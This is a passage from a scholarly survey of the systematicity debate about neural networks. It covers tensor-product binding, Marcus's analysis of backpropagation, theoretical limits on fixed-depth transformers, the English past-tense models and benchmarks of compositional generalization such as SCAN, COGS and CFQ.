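For "John loves Mary", the network binds John to agent and Mary to patient, and adds the two grids of products:

| | John as agent | Mary as patient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |
| Second row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |

To find the agent, the network multiplies each row of the sum by the agent's list, adds the products, and divides by 2, which is the sum of the squares of the numbers in that list:

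first row: (4 × 1 + (−2) × 1) / 2 = 1
second row: (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is John. The same calculation with the patient's list gives (3, 1), which is Mary. "Mary loves John" produces a different grid, with 4 and 2 in the first row and 3 and −1 in the second, and the same calculations then give Mary as the agent and John as the patient.

Retrieval is exact because the two role lists are perpendicular (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0), so Mary's contribution cancels when the network retrieves the agent. If the lists were not perpendicular, the result would mix the two fillers.

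In *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus compared how many units this method and simpler ones need. With 128 individuals and 4 roles, a network that sets aside one unit for every pair needs 512 units. With tensor products it needs only 23: 7 for the individual, 2 for the role and 14 for their products. But four roles coded on two units cannot all be perpendicular, so several bindings stored at once would interfere with one another.

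The sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", but no part of Smolensky's grid is a symbol for John, even though the network can recover that symbol from the grid. Smolensky therefore seemed to have found a way between the two halves of the dilemma. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that people can also train networks to recognize "John loves Mary" without recognizing "Mary loves John". On their view, a network is systematic only by accident unless something about networks makes it so. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026), Smolensky himself accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to make networks achieve what symbol systems achieve automatically.

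With tensor products, a network can represent who loves whom without symbolic slots, but this does not explain why every mind would represent it this way. Marcus adds that tensor products only store bindings, so a network still needs another mechanism to apply a rule to those bindings.

### Do symbol systems guarantee systematicity?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa made the same demand of the symbolic theory. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example, a symbolic machine whose vocabulary includes "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of these sentences with the names swapped. The machine is compositional, because every sentence has parts with fixed meanings, but it is not systematic. Rules that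 apply to their own output might guarantee that a machine able to represent a sentence can also represent its negation, but not that it can represent the sentence with the names swapped.

Aizawa compared connectionism and the symbolic theory to Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. To explain this, Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a special assumption that tied the two planets to the Sun. Copernicus needed no such assumption, because in his system both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. In Aizawa's view, connectionists and symbolic theorists both have to add an assumption, as Ptolemy did, to explain systematicity.

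Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that symbol systems are systematic "by default". To produce Aizawa's gaps, a programmer has to sort the names into classes and restrict where each class may appear, which makes the grammar longer. This defence is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from what must happen to which theory is simpler, and simplicity may help networks too. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, a single rule produces 100 million sentences of the form "noun verbs noun". A network too small to store each sentence separately can handle them all only if it reuses what it has learned about each word. Limited size could therefore be a mechanism of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, if training reliably finds such solutions.

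Eponon and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from Aizawa's argument. They claim that today's AI systems fail to recombine familiar parts because of their architecture, and that greater scale will not fix this. This does not follow, because an architecture can permit such failures without making them inevitable. If permitting them were enough to make them inevitable, Aizawa's machine would show that symbolic programs must fail in the same way.

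### Can good behaviour meet the challenge?

In 2023 Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a network trained on many small invented languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas found gaps in its behaviour, but their main objection would stand even if the network had made no mistakes.

They imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four sentences would be a good way to store this language, and probably the most efficient. A mind that used the list would behave systematically. But if every mind in the group had all four sentences, the list could not explain why none had only three, since a list of three is just as possible. An analysis of the sentences into two names and one relation could explain it.

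This reading is faithful to the 1988 paper, but it raises the suspicion that no result could ever count against the explanation claim.

Researchers have made at least two proposals for what would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, say that a network that behaves systematically would do so even without systematic internal representations, if the test really required systematicity. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that a single compositional network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would.

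The second proposal seems closer to the original question of why all minds are systematic. Researchers could train several hundred networks, starting from different random weights and using different samples of a language, and count how many end up with gaps. If almost none did, the training method would explain why those networks are systematic, though not necessarily why people are.

A defender of the symbolic view could still say that all these networks had implemented symbol systems. In 1998 Marcus explained why this is hard to settle. To show that a network implements a symbolic model, researchers have to match both its outputs and its internal states to the model's. To show that it doesn't, they would have to rule out every possible way of matching them, and there is no complete list. Any network that runs on a computer also matches at least one symbolic program, the one that simulates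 it. Marcus therefore suggested comparing a network with a stated set of reasonable symbolic models, which makes the explanation claim testable.

### Why Marcus's networks could not learn to copy

How systematic a trained network is depends partly on what its training covered. In 1994, the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley distinguished weak from strong systematicity. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle "Mary loves John" after seeing each of those words in the same position in other sentences, and strongly systematic if it can do so even when "Mary" was never the subject of a training sentence. Marcus's argument about training explains why networks in the 1990s had so much trouble with strong systematicity.

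To copy a binary number, a network needs only suitable weights from each input digit to the matching output digit. Marcus showed why training on even numbers alone does not find them. Backpropagation changes each weight by roughly this amount:

change = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit

With even numbers, the last input unit is always off. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error signal of 0.4, the change to a weight leading out of that unit is:

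0.1 × 0.4 × 0 = 0

The weight keeps its random starting value however long training goes on.

At the other end of the network, the correct value for the last output unit is always 0. Suppose that its activation is 0.3 and that a hidden unit with activation 0.5 feeds into it. Leaving out a factor for the slope of the activation function, the change is:

0.1 × (0 − 0.3) × 0.5 = −0.015

Marcus trained his networks to copy four-digit binary numbers that all ended in 0. Training lowered the weights into the output unit for the fourth digit until it stayed off. The calculation that adjusts these weights does not use the targets for the other output units, so learning to copy the first three digits did not teach the networks to copy the fourth. They therefore turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110).

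All the output units share the same hidden units, so learning about one digit might help with another. Marcus accepted that the hidden units might develop a useful code, but the network still has to learn the last step, from the hidden units to the output, separately for each output unit.

He also showed that the problem extended to units that had been used in training. He gave one network an extra input as a switch. With the switch off, the network had to invert every digit, and it was trained on all sixteen four-digit binary numbers. With the switch on, it had to copy the number, and it was trained only on numbers ending in 0. The inversion training had included many 1s in the last position, but the network still could not copy 1111. A network for predicting words failed in a similar way. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it could not complete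 "a blicket is a…".

### Which assumptions later designs dropped

Marcus's result depends on how the network represents its inputs. He defined the "training space" as all inputs made up of feature values that occurred in training. If each binary digit has its own unit, 7 lies outside the training space of 2, 4 and 6, because none of those numbers ends in 1 in binary.

Suppose instead that a single unit represents the whole number by its activation, and that the network multiplies this by one weight, w, to produce its output. Training it to copy 2, 4 and 6 sets w to 1, and it then copies 7 correctly. Marcus himself discussed this case. The network extends the rule because it can only multiply its input by w, which also prevents it from learning arbitrary pairings such as the names and numbers in a telephone directory.

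The argument also depends on every connection having its own weight. Many later designs use the same weights at many positions. LeCun's image-recognition networks already did this in the late 1980s, and transformers do it for every position in a text. If one small network with shared weights copies each digit in turn, it learns from the first three digits what to do with a 1 and applies the same weights to the fourth. Backpropagation works as before, but each shared weight is corrected using errors from all the positions.

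Completing "a blicket is a…" also requires the network to reuse a word from earlier in the sentence. Transformers can do this using attention, a mechanism that lets each position in the text collect information from other positions. A transformer can learn to copy a word whatever the word is, whereas Marcus's network had to learn a separate path for each word.

Language models also avoid most new symbols by dividing rare words into shorter pieces. Even "blicket" becomes a sequence of pieces that occurred in training. This puts many new words inside the training space, but Marcus's argument still holds for a symbol whose weights no example has adjusted. Goodale and Mascarenhas make the same point about Lake and Baroni's network, which cannot process any word outside its small fixed vocabulary.

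So Marcus was right about the networks he analysed, and he identified their flaw. He also described part of the remedy. He wrote that a computer copies a number by applying the same operation to every bit in parallel, and shared weights force a network to do much the same. He could fairly say that later designers supplied some of what he had found missing, but they did so without writing a rule for copying, and they kept the learning method he had blamed.

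### The limits of a fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long or difficult its input. In each layer, several "attention heads" at every position compute weighted averages of the information at other positions. This design makes transformers fast to train, because they can process all the positions at once, but it limits how many steps, each depending on the last, they can complete before producing the next word.

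Composing two functions is a simple example. Suppose a text lists the best friend of each of 1,000 people, then the home town of each person, and the question is where Ann's best friend lives. Answering takes two lookups, first to find that Ann's best friend is Ben and then to find that Ben lives in Oslo. With a single layer, the position that has to answer collects all its information in one round. It cannot pick out Ben's town because it does not yet have Ben's name.

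A single layer may not have room to collect all the towns at once. If there are 1,000 possible towns, the list contains about 1,000 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10,000 bits. A layer with 8 attention heads, each passing on 65 numbers of 16 bits, can deliver only 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou used this kind of counting in 2024 to prove that a single layer must get some of these questions wrong once the lists are long enough.

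A second layer solves this problem, since the first can find Ben and the second can find Oslo. Longer chains need more layers, though not always one for each step. In 2024 Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a similar limit for transformers with any fixed number of layers. For long enough chains and inputs, the amount of information at each position has to grow steeply with input length.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers, built from components much like perceptrons, can simulate any transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot track the positions of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. If they are right, a transformer that answers immediately cannot do it either, whatever its weights.

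These theorems concern the worst cases among inputs of unlimited length, so a model with a hundred layers may handle every series of swaps that anyone actually gives it. The theorems are still the strongest theoretical support for the scaling claim, because no amount of training data removes the limits they prove.

### What writing out the steps adds

The limits apply to what a transformer can compute before it produces its next word. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next word, and the network runs through all its layers again. To track the cups, it can write out the new arrangement after each swap. A few layers can work out each arrangement from the previous one and the next swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand written steps but no extra layers.

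Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way. These problems include sorting, finding the shortest route on a map and following the cups.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had come close to this point in 1988. They noted that people often do better with pencil and paper, which suggests that their knowledge goes beyond what they can hold in mind. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can use more tape without any change to its program. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could not expand its memory this way, because adding units changes the network. A language model that writes out its steps can expand its memory, since the text gets longer while the weights stay the same.

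Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a symbolic machine must make the symbols on its tape explicit, but that the rules for changing them may be built into its wiring. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, fits this description more closely than any network of the 1980s did. Whether it is such a machine depends on whether the network responds to the structure of what it has written, and the theorems do not settle that.

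These results also do not show that training will find the right weights. Marcus made the same complaint about earlier proofs that networks can approximate practically any function. He objected that they show some network with some weights can approximate the function, but not that a particular network will learn it. A proof that no suitable weights exist, however, also rules out learning.

Written steps can help with learning too. If the training examples for the cups contain only the starting position, the swaps and the final arrangement, the network has to learn the intermediate stages without being shown them. If the examples also contain the arrangement after every swap, backpropagation can adjust the network using the correct answer for each step. A mistake in one step can still make all the later steps wrong.

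## Early experiments on the English past tense and on rule learning by infants

In the first detailed test of what a neural network learns from real language, researchers trained one on the past tense of English verbs. Both sides of the debate made predictions about it, and psychologists had records of children's speech.

Children often use a few past tenses correctly at first, including irregular ones such as "went". Later they sometimes say "goed" or "comed", and over several years they return to the irregular forms. Once they accept an invented verb such as "rick" as the name of an action, they also tend to say "ricked". Psychologists took this as evidence that children learn a rule for adding "-ed".

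### A network that regularized verbs

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that behaved similarly without any such rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, which gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing against each other, though nothing in the wax describes that shape.

The network received the sounds of a verb's stem and produced the sounds of its past tense. It had no way to handle a sequence, so Rumelhart and McClelland turned each word into an unordered set of triples of neighbouring sounds. The triples for "came" are start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible triples, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would have taken about two billion weights, so they used triples of properties instead. One unit, for example, stood for a vowel between two consonants that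 block the flow of air through the mouth, and it was active for "came", "bid" and "map". The network had 460 such units at the input and 460 at the output.

Each output unit added up its weighted inputs and came on with a probability that depended on its threshold θ and on T, a setting for randomness:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − θ)/T))

If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, the training procedure raised the weights from all active inputs by 1 and lowered the threshold by 1. If it came on wrongly, the procedure did the opposite. This was Rosenblatt's method for perceptrons, which have a single layer of adjustable weights.

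Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten passes through a list of ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 passes through all 420. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped right after the change. For about twenty passes the network favoured forms such as "gived", and then the correct forms slowly recovered.

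A smaller network, with eight inputs and eight outputs, showed why. It first learned one example of an invented rule and one exception, as two unrelated facts. It then trained on 17 patterns that followed the rule, plus the exception. Nearly every correction now pushed the shared weights towards the rule, and the network began to apply the rule to the exception too. Once it made few mistakes on the regular patterns, most of the remaining corrections came from the exception, and after 500 passes it nearly always got both kinds right.

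The large network also matched children in some details. Preschoolers regularize verbs like "blow" most and verbs like "catch" least, and the network's rates of regularization followed roughly the same order. Double forms such as "camed" became relatively more common later in training, as they do in older children. The chapter also predicted that such forms would be common for verbs like "sing", whose endings hardly change, and rare for verbs like "sleep". This was a novel prediction in Lakatos's sense, but the published data on children did not separate the verb types.

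The last test used 86 verbs that the network had never seen, 72 of them regular. For 48 of the regular verbs, only the correct form was strong enough to count as a response. For 12 more, the correct form appeared alongside a wrong one. The network produced only wrong forms for six others, and nothing for another six, including "jump".

### Pinker and Prince's objections

In their long 1988 critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince called the model a "tour de force" for its explicitness but counted 24 failures on the 72 new regular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had reported the same results as 60 successes out of the 66 verbs that produced any response. The stricter count is a fairer test of whether the network had learned the regular past tense, since adults do not hesitate between "typed" and "typeded" and never say "membled"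 for "mailed".

Several objections concerned this particular model. Its triples could not distinguish some words, such as "algal" ("straight") and "algalgal" ("ramrod straight") in the Australian language Oykangand. A more serious objection was that the model's performance on irregular verbs began to dip exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland changed the training list. They had assumed that children's vocabularies suddenly gain many regular verbs at some point, but Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the mix of regular and irregular verbs stays much the same. Other changes to the list could have produced almost any learning curve.

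Other objections applied to networks of this kind generally:

- The network had no variable standing for "any stem", so what it did with a new verb depended on the verb's sounds. A rule that adds "-ed" to a stem ignores them.
- It represented a word only as a bundle of features. "Ring" and "wring" sound identical, so it could not give one the past tense "rang" and the other "wrung".
- English chooses between a "t" and a "d" sound in "walked" and "jogged" on the same principle as between "s" and "z" in "walks" and "jogs". Linguists state this once, but a network that learns only past tenses cannot share it with other endings.

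Pinker and Prince expected that some of these faults could not be repaired, or could be repaired "only by copying tenets of the maligned symbolic theory". By their test, a network implements a theory of rules if its designers gave it its structure because that theory required it. It is a real alternative if its structure follows from general facts about units and learning, in which case the rules only summarize what the network does.

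They also sketched a symbolic learner that infers rules from pairs of words. From "tip/tipped" and "walk/walked" it forms a rule that adds a "t" sound after certain consonants, and it strengthens the rule with each new example. While its rules compete, this learner would also produce "speaked", so children's errors do little to favour either account.

McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, later identified predictions that do distinguish the accounts. On Pinker's account, children acquire the regular ending suddenly, it applies uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage can disrupt it separately from memory for irregular verbs. Connectionists predict the opposite in each case. The evidence was mixed. People inflect odd-sounding invented verbs such as "ploamph" about as readily as "plip", which is consistent with a rule, but researchers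 disagreed about the studies of brain damage. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear which side had won.

### The objections retested

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, repeated the task with an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. One recurrent network takes in the stem one sound at a time, and a second produces the past tense the same way, using attention to draw on the first. This preserves the order of the sounds and removes the need for triples. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept a tenth for the final test. For comparison, they ran a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules of varying generality. The table gives the percentage of correct past tenses.

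| | Regular, in training | Regular, unseen | Irregular, in training | Irregular, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on past tenses | 99.9 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 28.6 |
| Network trained on four inflections | 100 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 28.6 |
| Rule learner | 99.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The 1986 network scored 48 out of 72, or 67%, compared with the newer network's 98.9%. The newer network's low scores on unseen irregular verbs are not a serious fault, because someone who has never heard "threw" ought to say "throwed". All its errors on irregular verbs were of this kind, and it produced no blends like "ated". It also trained faster when it learned four inflections together, which answers the objection about shared sound patterns.

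Kirov and Cotterell conceded that their network still could not tell "ring" from "wring", although a label for each word would fix this. The network also did not reproduce the dip. Its training list never changed, and its answers for individual verbs fluctuated instead, with "cling" alternating between "clinged" and "clung" until about the fortieth pass through the list. Children also fluctuate on irregular verbs, but Kirov and Cotterell warned against treating the network as a model of a child.

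This model's design came from translation software, and nobody built in stems, suffixes or classes of sounds, so by Pinker and Prince's own criterion it was not a copy of the symbolic theory. Their objections to the 1986 model were largely right, but their expectation about its successors was wrong for this task. The result is weaker evidence about Marcus's claim, which concerns features absent from training, because the unseen verbs were a random sample made of familiar sounds.

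### Accuracy without a human match

Researchers also compared networks with people on invented verbs. Albright and Hayes had asked people for the past tense of verbs such as "rife" and recorded how many said "rifed" and how many "rofe". Kirov and Cotterell used a rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) to measure how closely their network's ranking of such forms by probability matched their ranking by people's choices. Their network scored higher than the rule learner.

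They had trained only one network for this comparison. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained twenty with the same design and different random starting weights. All were nearly perfect on real verbs, but the correlation between their answers and people's varied widely. Corkery and colleagues then trained fifty more and pooled their answers, treating each network as one participant.

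| Rank correlation with people's answers | Regular forms | Irregular forms |
|---|---|---|
| Kirov and Cotterell, one network | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Corkery and colleagues, range of twenty networks | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Corkery and colleagues, fifty networks pooled | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Rule learner | 0.35 | 0.36 |

In this comparison, the pooled networks did better than the rule learner on regular forms and worse on irregular ones. The rule learner did best in six of the eight comparisons, which also used people's ratings of the forms and a second kind of correlation. The networks gave too much weight to irregular forms. For "chind", the pooled networks' top choice was "chound", whereas people most often left the verb unchanged.

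More training made the networks match people's judgements less closely. After 10 passes through the training data, their correlations with those judgements were 0.47 and 0.50, but they got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right. After 100 passes they got nearly all the real verbs right, but the correlations had fallen to about 0.3. In Kirov and Cotterell's test, the rule learner never ranked an irregular form highest, even for verbs in its training data, yet it predicted people's judgements of invented verbs fairly well. For both kinds of model, then, accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model resembles people.

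In later studies, neural networks still inflected invented words differently from people. German is a harder test than English because no plural ending covers most nouns, and speakers still extend some of the rarer endings to new words. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) compared encoder-decoders with German speakers on invented nouns. The networks extended the most common ending, but their answers did not vary as people's did, and they did not extend the rarer endings in the same way. *How do we get there?* (2022) trained transformers on English verbs and again found high accuracy on unseen regular verbs, but the transformers' answers on invented verbs correlated only weakly with people's.

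### Syllable patterns and seven-month-olds

Marcus entered the field through this debate. In the preface to *The Algebraic Mind*, he recalls that a lecture by Pinker on the past tense drew him to MIT, where the two studied children's errors such as "breaked". In 1999 he and three colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that tested whether infants too young to talk could learn rules from meaningless syllables.

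Each of their three experiments involved 16 seven-month-olds. For two minutes an infant heard three-syllable sentences that all followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", some in the familiar pattern and some in the other. They timed how long the infant looked towards a flashing light on the side the sound came from. In the first experiment the infants looked for about nine seconds on average when the pattern was unfamiliar and about six when it was familiar. Fifteen of the 16 looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern.

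The test syllables were new, so infants could not have relied on memory of which syllables tend to follow which. The second experiment ruled out certain cues from the sounds themselves. The third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so noticing one was not enough to tell them apart. But an infant who noticed whether the repetition came early or late would still have told them apart, without a general ability to bind variables. Looking times show that infants detected the difference, but not how they detected it.

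Marcus and his colleagues argued that a simple recurrent network could not do the same, because training would not have adjusted the weights for the new syllables. Several groups replied with networks that could. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a recurrent network to report whether each syllable matched the one before it, and it then distinguished the patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal came from a rule for comparing syllables. His description is fair, though infants may also have learned about repetition in their first seven months. Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes let their network keep learning during the test, with its central weights frozen, so it could fit the new syllables to the old pattern.

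Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale represented syllables by numbers for sonority, roughly how open and resonant a sound is. This put new syllables on the same scale as old ones, which made generalizing much easier, as it did for Marcus's one-unit network that copied numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley objected that this work did not show true acquisition of the grammar, and Shultz and Bale published a detailed reply. They held that their networks had discovered a relation of near-identity between syllables.

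In 2020 Atticus Geiger and colleagues removed two of these aids. They represented each item by an arbitrary list of random numbers and trained a recurrent network only on sequences that followed the ABA pattern, with no signal for "same" or "different". The network extended the pattern to new items. This result is good evidence against the view that such a network needs a rule from its teacher. It does not contradict Marcus's argument about untrained weights, because the new items used the same units as the old ones.

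## Experiments on combining known parts in new ways

Kirov and Cotterell tested their network on a random sample of verbs, but in other experiments researchers deliberately leave particular combinations out of training. They write a small grammar that produces every possible input with its correct output. They then remove all inputs that contain a chosen combination or exceed a chosen length, and train a network on examples from the rest, making sure that every part of the removed inputs still appears in training. Finally, they test the network on the removed inputs and on unseen inputs of the kind it was trained on. A network that fails only on the removed inputs has learned to handle familiar combinations but has not learned a rule that covers new ones.

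### SCAN

Lake and Baroni built the best-known test of this kind, SCAN, for their 2017 experiments on recurrent networks. It has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands, and the network has to turn each command into a sequence of actions. Take "jump opposite left after walk twice":

- "jump" gives JUMP
- "opposite left" puts two left turns before the action: LTURN LTURN JUMP
- "walk twice" gives WALK WALK
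- "after" puts the second part first: WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and trained each five times. The table gives the average accuracy of the best design in each test. In the last two tests, the training data included "turn left" or "jump" only as a complete command.

| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
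| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The networks did better with "turn left" than with "jump" because many other training commands, such as "walk left", also require a left turn. Training therefore included LTURN in the middle of sequences, but JUMP only as a complete answer. Lake and Baroni also compared the vectors that one network computed for each command, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", but "jump" scored no more than 0.15 with any other command, which shows that the network had not grouped it with the other verbs. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combined commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38%, and with 32 it reached 88%.

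Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One got "jump right and turn left twice" right but not "jump right and turn left". Networks failed on long commands partly because they stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Its accuracy still fell from 96% on sequences of 24 actions to 23% on sequences of 48.

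It is debatable whether the "jump" test was fair. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. João Loula, Baroni and Lake addressed the first concern in a follow-up that used only familiar words, such as "jump", "around" and "right", but left some combinations of them out of training. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks behaved considerably more systematically in this version, but Loula and his co-authors again concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

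### COGS and CFQ

SCAN covers only a tiny fragment of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to real language by having networks write out the meaning of a sentence as a logical formula. For "A cobra helped a dog", the correct output is:

cobra(x₁) AND help.agent(x₂, x₁) AND help.theme(x₂, x₄) AND dog(x₄)

In words, there is a cobra, a dog, and an event in which the cobra helps the dog. The number on each x is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from 0. An answer must match the correct formula exactly.

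The training set of about 24,000 examples had 21 deliberate gaps, and Kim and Linzen wrote 1,000 test sentences for each. For eighteen of the gaps, the test sentences put a familiar word in a familiar structure where it never appeared in training. "Hedgehog", for example, is only a subject in training but an object in the test. The other three gaps involve new structures. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. In the other two, training sentences nest phrases or clauses at most two levels deep ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced"), and test sentences nest them three to twelve levels deep.

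All the networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary unseen sentences. On sentences that combined known parts in new ways, transformers averaged 35%, and two kinds of recurrent network averaged 32% and 16%. These scores varied considerably between networks that differed only in random starting weights and the order of training examples. Nearly all the correct answers were on sentences with familiar structures, and accuracy on new structures was zero or close to it.

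Most people would also fail at twelve levels of nesting, but people can follow three to five, and no type of network got more than 3% of those sentences right. In about 90% of the errors on deeper sentences, the network ended its answer too early. Kim and Linzen also tried a transformer with five times as many weights, which did no better. Giving the networks 100 examples of each key word instead of one improved results a good deal on familiar structures but not at all on new ones.

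Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, took a different approach with CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, many of them about films. The network has to translate each question into a database query. A network might see "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" in training, and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" in the test. Keysers and colleagues did not choose the missing combinations by hand. They wrote a formula for how much two sets of questions differ, and then searched for a division into training and test sets in which the parts were equally common in both but the combinations were as different as possible. If a part or combination k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set, the difference is:

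divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

They set α to 0.5 for parts and 0.1 for combinations. Suppose two combinations make up 90% and 10% of the training set, but 10% and 90% of the test set. The divergence would be 0.40 with α at 0.5, but only 0.15 with α at 0.1. The lower setting therefore reduces the effect of differences in frequency, as long as a combination occurs in training at all. If none of the test combinations occur in training, the divergence is 1.

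A random division of CFQ has a divergence of 0 for combinations, and the hardest divisions reach about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy fell as divergence rose for all three network designs they tried. This is stronger evidence than a single failed test because it relates the size of the failure to how new the combinations were. A follow-up, *-CFQ* (2020), found that larger training sets kept reducing the errors, but new combinations remained difficult at every size.

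### How later methods did on the same tests

Scores on SCAN improved quickly once researchers designed networks for it. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, did better than recurrent ones, though *Compositionality decomposed* notes that their errors followed no pattern, so they had not fully mastered any rule. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported large gains from a recurrent network that processes syntax and semantics separately. Its designers wrote no rules for "twice" or "after", but they did build in an assumption about language. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) lists several other designs and training methods that do well on SCAN, and notes that researchers still disagree on the best design for such tasks.

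Some of the failures on COGS had more mundane causes. In 2021 Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a transformer's accuracy from 35% to 81% by adjusting basic settings, such as how it encodes the positions of words and when training stops. *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that three incidental details of the formulas greatly affected scores, so a network could fail because of the notation. The original 35% was therefore poor evidence that transformers cannot combine familiar words and structures. But the 81% does not show whether they can handle new structures, because 18 of the 21 gaps involve familiar ones, and a network that mastered only those 18 would score 86%. *ReCOGS* still reported that almost no models made progress on some parts of COGS, including modified phrases in a new position and deeper clauses.

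Pretraining, where a model first learns from large amounts of ordinary text, did not settle the matter by itself. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Linlu Qiu and colleagues, who tested models of various sizes on tasks like COGS. When they trained the models further on the task, larger models generally did no better than small ones, and sometimes did worse. When they only gave the models examples in the prompt, larger models did better, but smaller models with further training still beat them. These results supported the scaling claim at the time. Pretraining also weakens the test, because "hedgehog" as an object is not a new combination for a model that has already seen it thousands of times.

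Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google solved SCAN's length test the same year with a new way of prompting. They gave 14 worked examples to an OpenAI model trained on code, showing it how to break a long command into shorter ones, translate the shortest first, and use each answer to work out the next. The model got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer outputs. With ordinary step-by-step examples, it got 16%. SCAN had been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training, but leaked answers would not explain such a large difference between two ways of prompting.

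The theorems about written steps would lead one to expect this result. Each side can claim part of the success. The model had no symbolic component and correctly applied the procedure to commands longer than any in its examples, but people had worked out the procedure and written it into the prompt.

### Training on many small languages

In the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to look for rules if it practised on many tasks with similar rules. In 2023 they published a method based on this idea, called meta-learning for compositionality, in *Nature*. Goodale and Mascarenhas explain in detail how it works.

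Each training item is a miniature language with four words for colours and three words for operations. The examples might show that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue disc and "kiki" a green disc, that "dax blicket" means three red discs, and that "fep blicket" means three blue ones. The query is then "kiki blicket", and the right answer is three green discs. An ordinary transformer receives the examples and the query as one long input and has to produce the answer. The next item assigns new meanings to the words, so memorizing that "blicket" means "three times" would not help. The weights are fixed after training, so the network has to work out each new language from the examples in its input, much as a large language model picks up a task from examples in a prompt.

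The main test used languages with three operations. "After" swaps the parts on either side of it, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another. As with "jump" in SCAN, one colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, and the query combined it with the operations.

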